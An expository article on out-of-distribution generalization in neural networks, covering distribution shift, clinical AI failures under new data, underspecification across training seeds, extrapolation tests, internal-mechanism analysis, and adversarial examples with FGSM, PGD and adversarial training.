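# Out-of-distribution generalization as evidence of what neural networks learn

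## Distribution shift and three ways to test a network outside its training data

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on data that differ systematically from its training data. It matters in practice because models in use rarely keep receiving data exactly like the data they were trained on. It also matters for theory, because a neural network that does well on familiar data may have learned any of many different rules, and its behaviour on unfamiliar data helps to show which.

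### A network as a function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "dog". It computes the output through layers of simple units. A common unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A single ReLU puts one bend in the function, and thousands of them arranged in layers can give it a very complicated shape.

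*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier as dividing the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with one label. The border between two regions is a decision boundary. The network assigns a label to every possible input, including television static and scenes nobody has photographed. This full mapping from inputs to labels is the learned function, and the training examples include comparatively few of those inputs.

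Training needs a measure of error. The loss L is small when the output matches the known label y and large when it does not. A developer wants a low *risk*, meaning a low average loss over the whole distribution D that the examples come from:

risk(θ) = E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody has the whole of D. Developers have N examples from it, so they minimize the average loss over those, the *empirical risk*:

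empirical risk(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is what people usually mean by ordinary training. To estimate the true risk, developers hold back some examples and test the network on them. The estimate is sound if future inputs also come from D.

The empirical risk depends only on a function's values at the N training points, and infinitely many functions have the same values there. Which of them the network learns depends on the architecture, the training algorithm, the random starting weights and anything else that makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit equally well. These influences are together called *inductive bias*.

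A point belongs to the *support* of a distribution if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses this standard definition. Loosely, the training support is the region in which the training distribution can place examples. Two functions that agree within some tolerance throughout this region are observationally equivalent there.

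### What can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data the model is later given. Three kinds have their own names, and *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a simple example of each.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but the relation of label to input, p(y | x), stays the same. A network learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons.
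- **Label shift:** the labels change in frequency, but each label still goes with the same sort of input, so p(x | y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms remain what they were.
- **Concept shift:** p(y | x) itself changes. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States.

Papers use these terms differently. For example, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, so it helps to check how a given paper defines its terms.

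Without some assumption about how the old and new distributions are related, no method is guaranteed to work. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. Covariate shift is easier to handle. If cartoons were rare in training but are common in use, the developer can give each training cartoon more weight, in proportion to p_use(x)/p_train(x). This fails if training contained no cartoons, because p_train(x) is then zero and there are no examples to reweight.

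Theoretical guarantees also have trouble outside the training support. They typically bound the error on new data by the error on the training distribution plus terms for the size of the shift. One of those terms compares the labels that the two distributions give the same input. Chen and Xia point out that the training distribution gives no definite label to an input outside its support, so the term can take any value. They instead compare each new input with training inputs near it. This requires assuming that the model's output cannot change too steeply as the input changes, and the steeper the possible change, the weaker the guarantee. The assumption is demanding for neural networks, since small changes in input can flip their predictions.

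### A failure in breast-cancer screening

Some of the best-documented distribution shifts are in medicine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers picked the single cut-off that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms. At that cut-off, the system missed 2 of the 62 cancers that screening had found on Siemens machines and 12 of the 33 found on Philips machines. An executive at the company that makes the system said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

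A separate, lower cut-off for the Philips images still left 8 of the 33 cancers unflagged. This was a simulation on past images, so no patient went undiagnosed because of it, and the numbers of cancers are small. The researchers hypothesize that the system was trained on too few Philips images, but they also mention image processing and how patients were positioned as possible causes.

A failure of this kind doesn't always mean that the network learned the wrong thing. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently alongside normal care at two British screening services, starting in late 2023, with cut-offs chosen on data from about 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of the women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human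 readers. Yet given one breast with cancer and one without, it would still score the cancer higher about 98% of the time, as it had on the older images. The problem was that the cut-offs no longer suited the newer images.

The size of a shift alone does not determine how much harm it does. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. Models from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but the reverse was not true, even though any ordinary measure of distance between the two populations is the same in both directions.

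These cases are not unusual. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems after deployment, without changes to their parameters or decision thresholds, and none consistently maintained its validation performance. The predicted probabilities often drifted away from the real frequencies before the ranking of patients got noticeably worse.

### Who chooses the input, and how far away it lies

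Experimenters have three main ways of taking a network outside its training distribution on purpose.

In an adversarial test, a search algorithm chooses the input. It starts from an example x that the network gets right and looks for the small change r that does the most damage:

maximize L(f(x + r; θ), y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The inputs within distance ε of x form a small ball, and the experimenter usually sets ε so low that a person would see no difference that matters. An input in the ball that the network gets wrong is an *adversarial example*. The experimenter has to search for one because random noise is unlikely to produce it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks tolerate random noise of very large variance, but that for virtually any input, a tiny step in some direction changes the answer. The test therefore measures how the network does at the worst point in the ball,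 which can be very different from how it does at a typical one.

A test of natural shift uses inputs from another hospital, camera or year, or from the same groups of people in different proportions. The inputs are not chosen to target the network's weaknesses, and only some of them will look different from training inputs. The usual measure is average accuracy on the new source, sometimes compared with the accuracy expected from the network's test accuracy on the original source.

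An extrapolation test uses inputs that the training distribution could not have produced, and these can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The experimenter might choose a number ten times larger than any in training, a sum with more digits, or a new combination of familiar parts.

The three tests also differ in where the right answer comes from. An adversarial example keeps the label of the original, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. For a natural shift, somebody labels the new data. Beyond the training support, the training data don't determine the answer, so the experimenter has to choose a rule, such as ordinary addition. A network that breaks this rule has failed to learn what the experimenter intended, but it has not contradicted its training data. Extrapolation tests are therefore informative about inductive bias, but less straightforward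 as a measure of error.

### Is an adversarial image out of distribution if it looks ordinary?

An adversarial photograph of a dog looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog, but we can tell whether the training distribution could have produced it only if we know that distribution exactly.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele built a dataset of pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. These pictures all lie on a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of possible pixel values. For each adversarial picture, the researchers looked for the nearest point on that surface, which was almost always the original picture. The perturbation had left the surface at nearly a right angle, and the adversarial pictures were just outside the support. *GeoDetect* (2026)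 reports a similar departure in the internal representations of CLIP, a model that links images with text.

But a search can also stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues varied the shift or rotation of a letter instead of its individual pixels and still found mistakes, though with more difficulty. They regard these as ordinary generalization errors that more data would reduce.

The frequency of such errors seems to depend heavily on the experiment. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used a network trained on 66 million artificial images, and confining the search to the manifold made the attack over 90% less effective. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) found that such errors were common. They trained networks on about half a million computer-rendered images of objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn from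 known ranges, and searched only inside those ranges. For 71% of the correctly classified images, they found a misclassified one close by, with an average change of 1.83% in camera position.

The amount of data probably accounts for part of the disagreement. In simpler experiments with abstract data, Madan and colleagues found that networks began to resist the search only above a critical number of training examples, and that going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised this number almost a hundredfold. Their image networks were also only 58% to 82% accurate on ordinary test images, so there were plenty of errors to find. The random starting weights mattered too. One network that had resisted the search became vulnerable almost everywhere when the researchers retrained it from different starting weights.

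In the cases where this can be checked, an adversarial image usually lies slightly outside the support, and sometimes inside it. For natural photographs, *When adversarial examples are excusable* calls the matter "open for debate". A test is adversarial if it searches within a small ball, wherever the resulting image lies.

### Is every new image an extrapolation?

The other hard case comes from geometry. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the filled triangle with those points as corners. By one common definition, prediction is interpolation for inputs inside the hull of the training examples and extrapolation for inputs outside it.

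In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued that almost everything modern networks do is extrapolation by this definition. They begin with a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the convex hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about eleven trillion points. Intuitively, a point with so many coordinates is nearly certain to be more extreme than all earlier points in some direction.

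Real images behave in much the same way. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 150,528 numbers per image at the standard size. Balestriero and colleagues passed both collections through a trained network and kept only some of the 512 numbers it computes for each image. When they kept 10 numbers, about 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but when they kept 30, this fell to 0% for CIFAR and 1% for ImageNet.

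The result holds even though images have far fewer real degrees of freedom than pixels. It depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so even a one-dimensional curve gives the same result if it winds through enough dimensions.

A special test for extrapolation is useful even if every test image lies outside the hull of the training data, because the hull is different from the support. A new photograph from the same source as CIFAR-10 is in the support even if it falls outside the hull of the 50,000 training images. The pixel-by-pixel average of a frog image and a ship image from the training set is inside the hull, but no camera would have taken it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data force a model outside the hull even when the distribution hasn't shifted. Balestriero and colleagues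 conclude that position relative to the hull is a poor guide to performance, since networks do so well outside it.

How far a test input lies from the training data still matters. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the hull's diameter, and argues that this distance limits how far decision boundaries formed inside the hull can go wrong. By contrast, a network that learned arithmetic on numbers between −1 and 1 and is then given 1,000 must extrapolate by about 500 times the width of its training range. Artificial tasks also suit extrapolation tests because the experimenter sets the limits of the training data and so knows exactly where they are, whereas nobody knows this for natural photographs.

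## Why good test scores do not settle which function was learned

Many functions can have the same held-out test score, so the score leaves open which of them a network computes. The case for using unfamiliar inputs to find out goes like this:

1. Many functions fit the training data about equally well, and also do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution.
2. Training ends with one of them. Inductive bias and chance determine which.
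3. The candidates can differ greatly outside the training support.
4. A network's outputs there are therefore evidence of which candidate training selected.

Anyone with access to a trained network can run it on any input, and each output rules out every candidate function that gives a different output for that input. It is harder to infer a general rule from these outputs, such as "this network counts parentheses", because the rule also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

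### How much the training data can reveal

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make the starting point precise. Suppose the data come from one of two known processes, P₁ or P₂, each of which assigns a number to every input. The two are observationally equivalent, within a tolerance ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε:

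( E[ (P₁(x) − P₂(x))² ] )^(1/2) ≤ ε

Each label also carries random noise, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Somebody receives n training points and has to name the process behind them. Whatever method this person uses, for at least one of the two processes the chance of naming it correctly is no higher than

Φ( √n · ε / (2σ) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.25 and the ceiling is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The ceiling applies to training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

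For given inputs, each process predicts a list of n numbers, and the proof treats the problem as a choice between the two lists. The same kind of noise is added to either list, so the best possible method picks the list closer to the observed labels. If S is the distance between the lists, this method succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ). The average of S² is at most nε². Since Φ(√v/2σ) is a concave function of v, the average success rate is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ).

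With the same ε and σ, more data raises the ceiling, which reaches 95% at about 4,300 points, so it matters most when data are few or noisy. But if the two processes agree exactly in the training window, ε is zero and the ceiling stays at 50% for any n. For example, one function can be zero everywhere, while the other is zero up to the edge of the window and then rises in a straight line.

The bound concerns the process that generated the data. When the data do not determine how a function continues beyond them, Aguilar and colleagues attribute the outcome to the developer's choice of input representation, output representation, and model class.

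### Two networks that fit the same sine wave

In their simplest experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, with five hidden layers of 256 units, to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π. One received x and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct output, so a network that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

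| Input to the network | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The second network's task was easy because its inputs, sin x and cos x, take the same values for x from π to 3π as they do from −π to π. One of those inputs is also the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that two networks can be equally accurate in the training window and give completely different outputs outside it, but it doesn't show a network discovering that sine waves repeat.

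The data in this experiment had no noise, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound places no limit on such a case. In principle, the training points were enough to tell a sine wave from similar functions, such as its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, which differs from the sine by less than 1.1% in the window and diverges rapidly outside it. If the polynomial had been the true process, the second network's error outside the window would have been 99.8%. The first network had learned neither function, since its curve gradually levelled off.

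Choosing between models by their fit inside the window is also unreliable. In 300 trials with four ways of representing x, cross-validation selected the periodic one 81.3% of the time and a polynomial one in the rest. Validation on points just beyond the window selected the periodic one every time. In a related experiment with several periodic inputs, a representation whose frequency was wrong by 10% had a lower error inside the window than the exact one (0.004 against 0.008), but its error outside the window was about 30 times as large.

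### A hundred copies of BERT

The two sine networks received different inputs, so perhaps it isn't surprising that they diverged. But networks can diverge even when they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

The best-known demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

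McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model relies on careless rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies scored from 0% to 66% on pairs with subject and object swapped like this, averaging 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 4% to 76% when the first sentence contained a prepositional phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

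On passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", none of the 100 copies scored above 4% at recognizing that the senators had not necessarily helped the managers. A failure common to all the copies must come from something they share, such as the pretrained weights or the MNLI data. When scores vary widely between copies, the difference comes from chance in the training. Testing only one copy can't show whether its failure comes from chance or from something all the copies share.

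Networks trained with different seeds can therefore learn different functions, so a test of one network is evidence only about that network. A claim about what BERT learns from MNLI needs tests of many runs, and those runs may learn a range of functions rather than one.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many equally low minima, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 copies fits this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that handled word overlap relatively well and those that failed at it lie in separate basins. Basins are regions of possible weights where the loss is low, with higher loss between them.

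### Missing information or a wrong feature

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Their first example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from this period determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both pairs fit the early counts, and which one the fitting algorithm returns depends on where it starts. But with the first pair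 about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 4.5%.

When a model like this makes a bad forecast, it is because it lacked the information to choose correctly, not because it learned a misleading pattern. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use a feature that won't help on later data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they already thought were cancerous. Shortcut features like this would mislead any network that optimized its accuracy on those photographs. In an underspecified problem, a predictor with the desired behaviour fits just as well as the others, but nothing in the data favours it.

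The remedies differ as well. A developer has to change the data or the objective to deal with the ink, and may lose some accuracy on the original distribution. Adding information, such as a medical estimate of how long patients stay infectious, is enough for the epidemic.

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger network called BiT 30 times with different seeds, always starting from the same weights, which had been pretrained on 300 million images. They tested the networks on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, both in percentage points.

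| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied between seeds more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. But pixelation also lowered their accuracy by 56 points on average, and all of them shared this loss. The differences between seeds explain only how much each model's loss differed from the average. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied little between seeds even in absolute terms.

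Networks trained from different seeds can agree even where the data do not determine their behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues point out that seeds reach only some of the functions that fit, so variation between seeds can understate underspecification. In the sine experiment, the true sine wave fits the training data perfectly, but the networks that received x did not learn it. Their shared inductive bias led them to similar errors, of about 156% with a standard deviation of only 4 points across three seeds.

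The medical results were more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images, a difference unlikely to be due to sampling noise (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on different skin types, but only one of the four types examined showed variation that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

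D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and only its second layer learns. Very large networks of this kind have almost the same error on the training distribution whatever their random weights. Yet for each network, a small shift of all the inputs, in a direction that depends on its random weights, roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other networks.

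### Are the differences between seeds real?

Two networks can get different scores on a test set without either being better, because the test set is finite. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but hardly any of this variation reflected real differences in quality. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

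To estimate the real variation, Jordan calculated how much the scores would vary if each run's errors on different images were independent, and subtracted that amount from the observed variance. This left a standard deviation of 0.033 points for CIFAR-10. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.034 points on ordinary validation images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. Real differences between seeds therefore appeared mainly under distribution shift, and Jordan could not explain why.

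More recent systems can show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six random seeds and the same starting weights. On held-out audiobooks, the percentage of words the six resulting systems got wrong differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the gap reached 8.57 points, and the system with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest.

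More varied training data seems to make the choice of seed matter less compared with other choices. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed affected accuracy gaps between demographic groups more than an important design setting did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, which included more difficult recordings, this was true in only 6.

Whether a random seed that does well on one test set also does well on another seems to depend on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no small enough change to an input changes a network's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on different test sets was at least 96.6% for networks that read handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for the Mars Frost dataset.

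Equal accuracy is also a weaker condition than observational equivalence, because two networks can both be 76% accurate and make different mistakes. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets disagreed on average about the labels of 16% of ordinary ImageNet validation images. The networks were therefore different functions even within the training distribution, which an image-by-image comparison of their outputs would have shown but their scores did not. They differed more outside that distribution, disagreeing on 51% of ObjectNet images compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

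### What a limited set of tests can rule out

Any set of tests outside the training distribution is also finite, so infinitely many functions give the same answers on those tests and differ elsewhere. Such tests can rule out candidate functions, but to conclude that a network follows a particular rule, a researcher also needs reason to think that few plausible candidates are left.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Half of the million training strings were properly nested, like "(())", and were labeled "true". The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were labeled "false". A network could therefore succeed either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two totals.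 All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings.

The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". Most networks either accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, or rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A smaller group accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either counting or nesting, depending on the training settings and the seed.

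The choice of test strings matters. If they had all begun with a closing parenthesis, a network that only compared the totals and checked the first symbol would have appeared to understand nesting. That network would wrongly accept "())(()", where the totals are equal and the first symbol is right, but the second closing parenthesis comes too early. The most useful test strings are those on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. It also helps that the 270 networks fell into a few groups instead of scattering over every conceivable rule, whereas nobody has such a short list of candidates for a large language model.

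The networks that followed the first symbol on unfamiliar strings can't have been using that rule on ordinary ones, because it gets half of the "false" training strings wrong and the networks were almost always right on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is part of the learned function, but it may come from a different procedure than the one the network uses on familiar inputs.

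### When there may be no right answer

The training data do not determine the correct outputs for inputs outside their support, so an output there is wrong only relative to some restriction on which functions are allowed.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how many answers far from the training data are determined once a model has recovered the exact form of the rule. For a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant questions. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to questions in this group, and methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the training data marked the same questions as the most uncertain. Distance alone is therefore a poor indication of whether the data determine an answer.

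A network's output can still be evidence of what it learned when the right answer is undefined. In the sine experiment, the output of the network that received x levelled off beyond π, so the network had not learned a periodic function.

### What internal analysis can add

Researchers can also examine the computation inside a network, sometimes before testing it on unfamiliar inputs. Transformers contain attention heads, components that give more weight to some positions in the input than to others. A string of parentheses breaks the nesting rule at any position where more parentheses have closed than opened. Li and colleagues found heads that consistently distinguished these positions from the rest. Networks that had such heads when tested on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

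However, the heads did not always cause a network to follow the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, some networks became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but networks with another type of nesting-related head became better at it. Those heads were a sign that a network had learned the rule, but they interfered with its use. On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on those strings would have shown little effect.

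Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with internal features that do cause the output. In one of their five tasks, a language model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. They located where the model represents the intermediate steps, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. Then they changed the prompts, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. To predict whether the model had answered a new prompt correctly, they copied its representation of the intermediate steps into the model's processing of familiar prompts. If this changed the output to match the answer to the new prompt, the mechanism was probably still working and the answer was probably right.

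On unfamiliar prompts, this method outperformed both the model's own confidence and predictors that used internal features without checking their causal role. It raised the average AUC-ROC, which measures how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods. But researchers must first identify the mechanism on prompts that the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues likewise needed a population of networks with known behaviour to establish which attention patterns went with which rule.

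## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Two functions that fit a set of photographs equally well can give different outputs for other images, including images very close to those photographs. Adversarial attacks search for these nearby differences, and adversarial training changes the training objective to require correct outputs throughout a small region around each image.

### A changed prediction and a bounded perturbation

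For an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, the two conditions for an adversarial example are a changed prediction and a perturbation r within the budget ε:

f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖r‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and researchers mostly use one of three.

- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any single number in the image. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every pixel, but each one only slightly.
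- **ℓ₂** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- **ℓ₁** is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. It allows large changes to a few pixels.

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ₂. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on all 3,072 colour values in an image has an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74, which is about 3.5 times the ℓ₂ budget. The perturbed values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid.

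Some attacks instead look for the smallest r that changes the prediction, which gives the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat both searches as versions of one optimization problem.

### The one-step gradient attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Consider a linear classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "dog" if the total is positive. After a perturbation, its score is

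w · (x + r) = w · x + w · r

If no input may change by more than ε, the largest possible increase comes from moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

r = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε · Σ|wₖ|

Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, all the weights have size 0.01, and ε is 8/255. The aligned changes raise the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel out, and the typical effect is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned changes would therefore turn an image with a score of −0.5 into a "dog", while random ones would hardly affect its score. With d inputs, the aligned effect grows in proportion to d and the random effect only in proportion to √d.

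A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss is approximately

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · ∇ₓL

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises with each input. The same argument gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

An attacker with access to the weights can find this gradient with about as much computation as one training step. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

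The linear approximation is not very accurate around the image, however. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined at bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along lines leading away from an image. The FGSM direction crossed significantly more of them than random directions did, which gives an attacker a reason to recalculate the gradient along the way.

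### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by taking many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any input that has gone more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all colour values between 0 and 1.
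5. Repeat from step 2, typically 10 to 50 times.

In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ; θ), y)) )

With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 0.500 can end anywhere between about 0.469 and 0.531.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss that is not the highest point in the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images to see how much this matters. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

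### Training on the worst nearby image

Instead of the average loss on the training images, Mądry and colleagues proposed minimizing the average of the worst loss near each image:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + r; θ), y) ]

The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. The algorithm takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each using the current weights, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because each update changes which perturbations raise the loss most. Distributionally robust optimization has the same min-max form but maximizes over whole data distributions.

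If the inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it. PGD only approximates this maximum, so adversarial training does not guarantee such robustness. Still, Mądry and colleagues trained networks that kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network must be much larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, probably because its decision boundary has to be more complicated.

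In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adversarial training on a fairly small network, ResNet-18. They trained one copy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images perturbed by 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They attacked both with an improved form of PGD at various budgets.

| Attack budget | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
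|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

The network with adversarial training had no sharp limit at the budget used in training. Its accuracy fell steadily, reaching 12.0% at 16/255.

Replacing PGD with the one-step attack, FGSM, reduces the computation needed for training but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on FGSM images with a perturbation budget of 4/255 were 61.6% accurate under a strong attack with the same budget. At 8/255, the same method produced networks that were 84.9% accurate on ordinary images and 0.0% accurate under attack. Networks that collapse like this can still do well against FGSM, so they have learned to resist that method of finding perturbations rather than perturbations in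 general.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. A successful attack on an image proves that such a perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none does, since a better search might find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. For one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, it was 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under a stronger set of attacks. A certificate of robustness, where one is available, gives a lower bound.

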